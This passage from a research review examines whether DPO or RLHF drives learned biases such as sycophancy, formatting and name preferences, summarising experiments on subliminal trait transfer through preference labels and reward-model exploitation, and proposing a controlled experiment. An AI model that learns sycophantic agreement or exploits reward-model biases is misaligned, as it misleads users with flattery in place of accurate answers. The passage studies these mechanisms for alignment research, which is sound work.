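Blank and colleagues think the student's sycophancy comes from the difference in sycophancy between the model that wrote the chosen response and the model that wrote the rejected one. To test this, they trained students on pairs from nine models in three families. The log of the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates, chosen over rejected, predicted the student's rate well, with an R² of 0.76.

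Most of that fit depends on one model. Qwen3-0.6B gave in only 0.6% of the time, so the six pairings that include it have extreme ratios. If we repeat the calculation for the other ten pairings, R² is only about 0.18. Size predicts the direction of the change equally well. Choosing the larger model's answers usually raised the student's sycophancy above the SFT rate of 12.5%, and choosing the smaller model's usually lowered it. Size and author sycophancy each give the right direction in 14 of the 16 pairings. They disagree in these four:

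| Chosen author, over rejected author | Chosen author's rate | Rejected author's rate | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, over Qwen3-4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, over Qwen3-14B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B, over OLMo 2 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B, over OLMo 2 32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 17.9% |

When OLMo 2 models wrote the answers, the student became more sycophantic if the chosen answers came from the smaller model, which was the more sycophantic of the two. When Qwen models wrote them, the student became more sycophantic if the chosen answers came from the larger model, which was slightly less sycophantic, and this effect on the student was three times as large. The sycophancy of the models that wrote the answers is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Larger models may share some other habit that the student exaggerates, such as readily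 revising their answers when a user asks.

Tülu 3 shows that DPO doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. Its developers used a GPT-4o judge to choose among answers from many models. Blank and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter version's sycophancy rate fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO. When they replaced the answers to the same prompts with answers from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, labelled by the size rule, DPO raised the rate to 27.0%. The starting model and prompts hadn't changed, so the new answers and labels caused the difference. The experiment doesn't show how much of it came from using answers from only two models and how much from dropping the judge.

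### Whether RLHF would learn the same habits

Blank and colleagues did not train an explicit reward model on these pairs and optimise a policy against it, so we don't know whether RLHF would have produced the same rise. In theory, if the reward model learned to favour the chosen author's habits, PPO could spread them to new answers. But the reward model would also have to give higher scores to answers that give in to an objection, even though the pairs contained almost none. The results from the other contrastive methods don't settle this, since none of them uses a separate reward model.

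The closest evidence comes from research on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write lists of invented words or numbers. They gave a judge model a favourite animal and had it score each list by the probability it assigned to the text. Reinforcement learning on these scores shifted the writing model's preferences towards the judge's animal in 17 of 46 usable experiments. The shifts were small. In one example from the paper, the relative likelihood of two animal names changed by about 7%.

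So a scoring model can pass on a hidden trait even when the policy trains only on its own answers, as it does in RLHF. But the judge in this experiment was a language model with an artificial preference and had not been fitted to ratings. Kim and Choi also detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between models with different architectures and pretraining data, but the student in that study learned from the teacher's text or token probabilities, which carry much more information than a single score. RLHF may therefore pass on fewer of these hidden traits than DPO does, particularly if the reward model and the policy come from different families, but no one has compared the two methods directly.

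### When people supply the labels

Nobody rated the pairs in these experiments, so the experiments don't directly show what happens with human data. Human raters don't choose the same model's answer every time, but they may prefer one model for good reasons and accidentally reward its other habits. Suppose two models each answer every prompt, and raters who don't care about tone choose the better model's answer 65% of the time because it is more accurate. The better model uses a confident tone in 70% of its answers, and the other model does in 30%.

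In mixed pairs, the confident answer comes from the better model 84% of the time. If tone is unrelated to accuracy within each model's answers, raters choose the confident answer in about 60% of these pairs (0.65 × 0.84 + 0.35 × 0.16). That is a label tilt of about 0.42, nearly the same as in the earlier example where 60% of raters chose agreement. DPO and RLHF would both learn from this tilt, and someone looking only at tone and the ratings would conclude that people like confidence.

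Human datasets differ in how well an answer's authorship can predict its label. It can't if both answers come from the same model under the same settings. Authorship is more likely to predict the label in Chatbot Arena, where people compare different chatbots. Ivison and colleagues found that training on its ratings reduced safety, and part of that loss could reflect the habits of popular chatbots as well as the volunteers' taste. Including answers from more models helps only if a habit is unrelated to quality across those models. As Curci and colleagues point out, if better models generally write longer answers, length will be associated with quality even in a large and varied pool.

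Developers can also introduce the problem by adding to an existing dataset. *More is Less* (2025) tested DPO for safety on pairs that combined chosen answers from existing datasets with rejected answers generated by models. The trained models remained vulnerable to harmful requests, apparently because they had learned to tell the two sources apart. Matching the answers for length, format or relevance didn't solve this.

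Existing human ratings contain pairs that could teach sycophancy. Blank and colleagues selected about 27,000 pairs from Tulu 2.5, a public collection that includes hh-rlhf and StackExchange votes. They chose the pairs where telling a model to yield to social pressure most increased its relative probability of giving the chosen answer. DPO on these pairs produced a more sycophantic model than DPO on randomly selected pairs. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), pairs selected this way look unrelated to the behaviour they teach, and their effect carries over to different student models. Because the pairs were deliberately selected, the result doesn't show that the full collection makes models sycophantic.

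Labels can carry hidden biases even when one model writes both answers. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model write all the answers, which were only sequences of numbers. A second model, given an artificial preference for one animal, supplied the labels. DPO on these labels shifted the neutral model towards that animal, and swapping the labels shifted it away, though the effect was weak for one of the three animals tested. The second model picked the sequences that its artificial preference made most probable, which human raters cannot do. It is unknown whether people's choices contain similar hidden patterns.

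## What evidence would separate the objective from the data

A model's bias after preference training could come from the raters' choices, from something else in the preference data, or from the training objective. Researchers can't tell from the ratings alone how biased the raters were. Ferrara and colleagues proved that when all raters share a bias towards a feature, their choices look just as they would if the feature made answers better. Researchers therefore need to change the ratings deliberately and train models on each version with both DPO and RLHF.

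### Why ratings alone can't settle it

In Ferrara and colleagues' model, rater k judges an answer by its real quality r, plus a personal bonus θ_k if the answer has the feature. Let δ be 1 for answers with the feature and 0 for the rest. Now add any number c to the quality of every answer with the feature, and subtract c from every rater's bonus:

$$(r+c\,\delta)+(\theta_k-c)\,\delta=r+\theta_k\,\delta$$

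The total stays the same, so the model predicts every choice as before. Apart from changes that never affect a comparison, this is the only change the ratings can't rule out, as long as all the raters are linked, directly or through other raters, by mixed pairs they judged in common. The ratings therefore show how much more biased one rater is than another, but not how biased the raters are on average.

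The choice of c can greatly change the policy. Suppose again that raters choose agreement over correction 60% of the time, a gap of 0.405, and that the reference policy agrees with 30% of mistaken users. These ratings fit three cases equally well, each with β = 0.1. If the whole gap reflects quality, the ideal policy agrees with 96% of mistaken users. If the whole gap is bias, the ideal policy still agrees with 30%. If agreement makes an answer worse by 0.3, while raters have a bias of 0.705 towards it, the ideal policy agrees with only 2%.

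Only outside information can separate the objective from the data. A developer who wants accuracy already knows that agreeing with a false belief is a fault. For invented signatures, the developer might decide that men's and women's names should be equally common. Length has no such natural target, because a longer answer is sometimes better. Ferrara and colleagues also suggest collecting a few ratings from people known to be unbiased, but haven't tested this.

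Comparing how DPO and RLHF respond to a skew in the preference data is easier than deciding how much of that skew is justified by the quality of the answers. If researchers change the skew by a known amount, they can measure how much the model trained with each method changes in response.

### DPO with planted and real biases

In the experiment with signed answers, DPO raised the probability of signing with a woman's name from 0.50 to 0.96. About a fifth of the pairs contained the same answer twice, signed with different names, so quality couldn't affect the choice. These pairs had a tilt towards women's names, which won with log-odds of 0.95. At β = 0.1, the exact optimum would multiply this tilt by ten, raising the policy's log-odds of signing with a woman's name by 9.5. The actual rise was about 3.3, or about 3.5 times the tilt. DPO enlarged a weaker tilt of 0.70, towards names associated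 with Black Americans, about 6.6 times. The formula for the optimum predicted the direction of both shifts but not their relative size.

Ferrara and colleagues then tested a correction, BA-DPO. It adds a learned number to the gap in implicit reward when only the chosen answer has the feature, and subtracts it when only the rejected answer does. The number can account for the raters' bias, so the policy learns less of that bias. In Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.1 8B, the correction removed 81–95% of DPO's shift, with no loss in judged quality. The corrected models also stayed closer to the reference policy.

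The ratings don't determine how a tilt is divided between the learned number and the policy, so the division depends on how training proceeds. The learned number had a much higher learning rate than the policy and absorbed most of the tilt early. In a test on the smaller model, quadrupling the policy's learning rate reduced the share of bias removed from 93% to 72% for gender and from 84% to 55% for race, while the learned number for gender stayed almost the same. Two models trained on the same ratings with the same loss can thus end up with different biases, so a comparison of DPO and RLHF also has to control for how fast each policy learns.

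Ferrara and colleagues also used MultiPref, a dataset with 30,847 usable judgments from 227 real raters. When one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, raters preferred the longer one 73% of the time, a tilt of 0.99. DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers by 96 tokens and the larger model's by 68, and the correction removed about half of each increase.

The same raters favoured answers with Markdown formatting almost as strongly, with a tilt of 0.98. Yet DPO raised the share of formatted answers by only 3.5 percentage points in the smaller model and 0.7 in the larger one, within the variation between runs. The bias had still entered the implicit reward, which measuring only the model's answers would have missed. The implicit reward predicted raters' choices about 7 points more accurately on pairs where formatting differed than on pairs where it didn't.

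### DPO and PPO with the same biased reward model

Ferrara and colleagues didn't train an RLHF model. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared methods but gave them all the same biased reward model. They removed every answer with bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback with 71,600 pairs. They then added pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, and always labelled the formatted one as better. Adding about 500 of these pairs, or 0.7% of the data, raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. A similar test raised its preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

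Adding 500 biased ratings would change the overall tilt toward formatted answers much less in an ordinary dataset with thousands of other mixed pairs. Here, the added pairs were the only mixed pairs left, and the formatted answer won all of them.

They then used a reward model with both biases to train Llama 3 8B in three ways. For ordinary DPO, the SFT model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the reward model's favourite and least favourite became a pair. Iterative DPO repeated this in three rounds, each with answers from the latest model. PPO used the reward model's scores directly. Converting the results to log-odds puts the two features on the same scale:

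| Training | Answers with bold text | Rise in log-odds | Answers with lists | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.4% | – | 27.0% | – |
| Ordinary DPO | 4.2% | 2.5 | 44.8% | 0.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 4.6 | 55.6% | 1.2 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 4.4 | 46.9% | 0.9 |

PPO increased the use of bold text much more than ordinary DPO, but it increased lists only slightly more. Iterative DPO increased both the most, so training on newly generated answers may matter more than whether the algorithm is PPO. But the comparison is confounded because iterative DPO also replaced its reference policy after every round, which let the model move further from where it began. PPO also started with a KL weight of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO, and the paper doesn't report how far each model moved.

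Best-of-N selection exploited the same biases without further training. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, increasing N from 1 to 256 raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues never ran DPO on the original biased pairs, so their experiment shows how different methods exploit one reward model, but not whether DPO would have learned the same bias without that model.

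### A small comparison on sycophancy

A personal blog series comes closer to the missing comparison. *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic* fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to flatter users, then ran DPO on 3,074 pairs in which the honest answer was always preferred. *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace* trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT model, and used it for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that generates several answers to a prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

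The overall sycophancy score fell from 0.467 to 0.268 with DPO and to 0.169 with GRPO. But GRPO had a smaller KL weight, and the author chose this run from several attempts. Another GRPO run, which reduced the reward to good or bad, scored 0.312. The gap between the two GRPO runs was larger than the gap between the better one and DPO. GRPO also left the model more sycophantic than DPO did about poems and weak arguments, and it made the model hedge more often. Reinforcement learning may have fit the labels more closely on factual questions, but these runs can't show that the objective was responsible.

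### Changing only the labels

Most experiments vary either the data or the method, but not both. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), for example, compared datasets using only DPO, and noted that different methods can need different data. To separate the two influences, researchers need to train a model with each method on each version of the data.

The prompts and answers should stay the same across three versions of the labels. The first keeps the raters' original labels. The second balances the labels on the mixed pairs so that the feature no longer affects which answer wins. The third reverses the feature's effect, so that the raters' preference for agreement becomes an equally strong preference for correction.

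Simply swapping all the labels would also reverse what they teach about quality. In OLMo 3, for example, this cut sycophancy to 0.6% but also made the model less accurate. Researchers could instead estimate how strongly quality favours the answer with the feature, q, and how much the feature itself adds, t. They could then draw new labels in which that answer wins with probability

$$\sigma(q+t),\qquad \sigma(q)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sigma(q-t)$$

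for the original, balanced and reversed versions. Suppose a correction is better than an agreeing answer by 1.0, and raters have a tilt of 0.4 towards agreement. The agreeing answer then wins 35% of the time under the original labels, 27% under the balanced labels and 20% under the reversed ones. The correction remains the better answer in all three.

To estimate t, researchers can ask people to compare edited versions of one answer that differ only in the feature. The experiment only needs to measure how strongly the feature affects people's choices, not whether they are right to care about it. Researchers should also redraw the original labels from the fitted formula and check that DPO and RLHF behave as they do with the real ratings. Otherwise, an error in the formula could be mistaken for an effect of balancing.

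Balancing the mixed pairs may miss some bias. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* traced sycophancy to faint differences spread across pairs that contained no obvious sycophancy. Having the same SFT model write both answers in every pair would remove the most likely source of such differences.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared DPO on pairs that discouraged sycophancy with a control, DPO on pairs with the chosen and rejected answers swapped at random. Random labels contain no consistent preference, so if they still make a model more agreeable, the raters' choices can't be the cause.

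### Changing only the objective

Researchers would train or select answers in five ways with each version of the labels:

- ordinary DPO;
- a reward model followed by PPO;
- best-of-N selection with that reward model;
- DPO on the original pairs, relabelled by the reward model;
- PPO with the finished DPO model's implicit reward.

The last two are crossovers, which combine one method's source of reward with the other's way of training.

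When the reward model relabels pairs for DPO, each label should be sampled with the probability that the model predicts. If raters chose agreement 60% of the time, this keeps the preference at 60%. Always choosing the higher-scoring answer would raise it to 100%, because an accurate reward model would score agreement slightly higher in every mixed pair. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues always labelled the top-scoring answer as chosen, which may have strengthened the bias in their DPO models.

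The other crossover works because, as *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) explains, a finished DPO policy also supplies an implicit reward model. Let β′ be PPO's KL weight. If PPO maximises DPO's implicit reward, its exact optimum is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta/\beta'}$$

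When β′ equals β, the optimum is the DPO policy itself, so PPO should reproduce DPO's bias. If it doesn't, PPO has not reached the optimum. When β′ is half of β, every change in the log-probability difference between two answers doubles, so PPO would enlarge any bias that DPO had learned.

Comparing the five approaches two at a time helps to locate a difference:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference would suggest |
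|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO and reward model with PPO | Ratings and starting model | The methods differ somewhere |
| Ordinary DPO and DPO on relabelled pairs | Answers and DPO loss | The reward model has changed the preferences |
| DPO on relabelled pairs and reward model with PPO | Reward model | Fresh answers or PPO's updates matter |
| PPO with each kind of reward | PPO and its prompts | The two rewards generalise differently |
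| Ordinary DPO and PPO with implicit reward | Implicit reward | PPO stopped short or became unstable |
| Best-of-N and reward model with PPO | Reward model | Training the policy changes more than selection does |

The comparison with relabelled pairs does not separate the effect of newly generated answers from the effect of PPO's updates. Swamy and colleagues avoided a similar problem by using DPO as the optimiser both for fixed answers and for newly generated ones. Adding their online version of DPO to the comparison would show whether PPO itself makes a difference.

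### Starting points and distance

All the policies and reward models should start from the same SFT model and share the same rated pairs, and PPO should use the prompts from those pairs. Otherwise, a difference between starting models or prompts could look like an effect of the objective.

Researchers should compare models at the same KL distance from the reference policy, since a model that has moved further has had more chance to become biased. They can run each method at several values of β, save checkpoints during training and plot bias against KL distance. If DPO and RLHF follow the same curve, a difference between their final models may reflect only how long or how strongly each was optimised.

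For best-of-N selection, the distance is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, according to work cited in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), or about 1.8 at N = 16 and 4.5 at N = 256. In Ferrara and colleagues' small DPO model, the distance is 0.037 per token, or roughly 7.9 per answer of about 213 tokens. Best-of-N would need about 7,000 samples per prompt to reach that. Lambert notes that PPO also moves much further than best-of-N, so researchers would have to compare best-of-N with early DPO and PPO checkpoints.

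Equal KL distance doesn't guarantee equal optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) warns against using KL to compare algorithms, because a policy can change a lot without affecting its reward. A small, well-aimed change can also have a large effect on behaviour. Researchers should therefore also compare models with equal quality gains, measured on answers that don't differ in the feature being studied. A difference in bias would be more convincing if it appeared under both comparisons.

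Distance also affects quality, so comparing single checkpoints could mislead. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the quality of models trained with DPO and similar methods rises with distance and then falls, much as it does with RLHF. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that performance depends jointly on distance and the amount of training data. Repeating the experiment with a smaller and a larger dataset would show whether a difference in bias disappears with more ratings.

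### Enough prompts and enough runs

Small differences require large tests. To tell a 30% rate of agreement from a 33% rate, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each model needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(0.30\times0.70+0.33\times0.67\big)}{0.03^2}\approx 3{,}760$$

prompts. The gap is only 0.14 in log-odds, about a third of the tilt in the 60% example. Checking whether the effect of changing the labels differs by 3 points between DPO and RLHF would take about 7,500 prompts for each of the four models involved.

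Giving every model the same prompts can reduce these numbers, but perhaps not by much. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often a model endorsed users' actions before and after DPO. On one set of prompts, the average rate hardly changed, but the model's verdicts on individual prompts often did, so researchers should look at both. The agreement score (Cohen's κ) between the verdicts before and after DPO was only 0.36. If two models' answers had a correlation of 0.36, the test above would still need about 2,400 prompts.

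More prompts can't remove random differences between training runs. If repeated runs of one method varied with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, detecting a 3-point difference would take about seven runs of each method, even with unlimited prompts. The share of formatted answers in Ferrara and colleagues' small DPO models varied by about this much over three runs, but the study used only 300 prompts, so sampling error could explain much of the variation.

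With seven runs, three versions of the labels and four ways of training a policy, the experiment would need 84 policies and 21 reward models at each value of β. That is feasible for small models. Ferrara and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter DPO runs took seven to nine hours each on one GPU, although PPO usually takes longer.

### Measuring bias at every step

Researchers can't tell from the final rate of agreement where the bias entered, so they should measure the effect of agreement on the labels, the reward model's scores, DPO's implicit reward and the trained model's answers. In the simple case where all agreeing answers have one reward and all corrections another, the log-odds that labelers prefer agreement to correction should equal the average gap in the reward model's scores, the average gap in implicit reward, and β times the rise in the policy's log-odds of agreeing. A smaller gap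 in implicit reward would suggest that DPO hadn't finished fitting the labels. If the reward model's gap were larger than the labels imply, that would suggest it had exaggerated the labelers' preference.

The same edited pairs can test the labels and both kinds of reward. Comparing answers within a pair also avoids a problem that Yang, Zehr and colleagues noticed when they scored datasets for sycophancy: human and model-written answers can score differently just because of their style. The model's own answers need separate tests:

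| Feature | Edited pair | Test of the model's own answers | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | One answer accepts a false belief and the other corrects it | How often the model accepts a false belief, and how often it abandons a correct answer | Agreement with users who are right |
| Confidence | Both make the same claims, but only one expresses doubt | Average stated confidence minus actual accuracy | Accuracy and the rate of hedging |
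| Neutrality | Both describe the evidence accurately, but only one reaches a conclusion | How often the model withholds a conclusion | Separate results for settled and disputed questions, and for refusals |

The check on agreement would detect a model that had simply learned to contradict everyone. The test of abandoned answers could follow *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* in using only questions that every model initially answered correctly, so that differences in knowledge can't explain which model gives in more often. In personal advice, where there may be no false belief, a useful substitute is how often the model endorses users' actions.

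Researchers should measure both the probabilities a model gives to answers and the answers it writes. Ferrara and colleagues' reference policy gave names associated with Black Americans a total probability of 0.52, but 79% of its sampled signatures used them. Many of these names began with the same few tokens, which the sampling settings favoured. In *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace*, a user's wrong suggestion still had an effect of about 0.26 on the GRPO model when measured by token probabilities, but only 0.027 when measured in its full answers.

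### What each explanation predicts

The results would fit a simple equation. For method m and label tilt t, let the rise in the model's log-odds of showing the feature be

$$s_m(t)=c_m+k_m\,t$$

The constant c_m is the change that remains when the labels are balanced. The slope k_m is how strongly the method responds to the labels, and at the shared optimum it is 1/β for both DPO and RLHF. With repeated runs, researchers can tell a real difference in slope from chance, which was not possible with Ivison and colleagues' single runs.

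Suppose the reference policy agrees with 30% of mistaken users, the original tilt is 0.41 and β is 1. The table lists the rates of agreement under simple versions of four explanations, for the original, balanced and reversed labels in that order. It assigns the extra bias to RLHF, but the same patterns could occur with DPO.

| Explanation | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The labels alone cause the bias | 39%, 30%, 22% | 39%, 30%, 22% |
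| The RLHF objective alone causes it | 30%, 30%, 30% | 39%, 39%, 39% |
| The labels cause it, but RLHF responds twice as strongly | 39%, 30%, 22% | 49%, 30%, 16% |
| Something else in the shared data causes it | 39%, 39%, 39% | 39%, 39%, 39% |

Training on the balanced labels distinguishes the first explanation from the last, which training only on the original labels can't do because both methods end up at 39%. The reversed labels help distinguish an objective that always encourages agreement from one that follows the raters more strongly in either direction.

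If RLHF responds more strongly, the crossovers can help explain why. If the reward model exaggerated the raters' preference, DPO on relabelled pairs should also show the stronger response, while PPO with DPO's implicit reward should not. If PPO's updates or its fresh answers are responsible, the pattern should reverse. If the difference disappears when the models are equally far from the reference policy and have improved equally in quality, the most likely explanation is that one method optimised harder.
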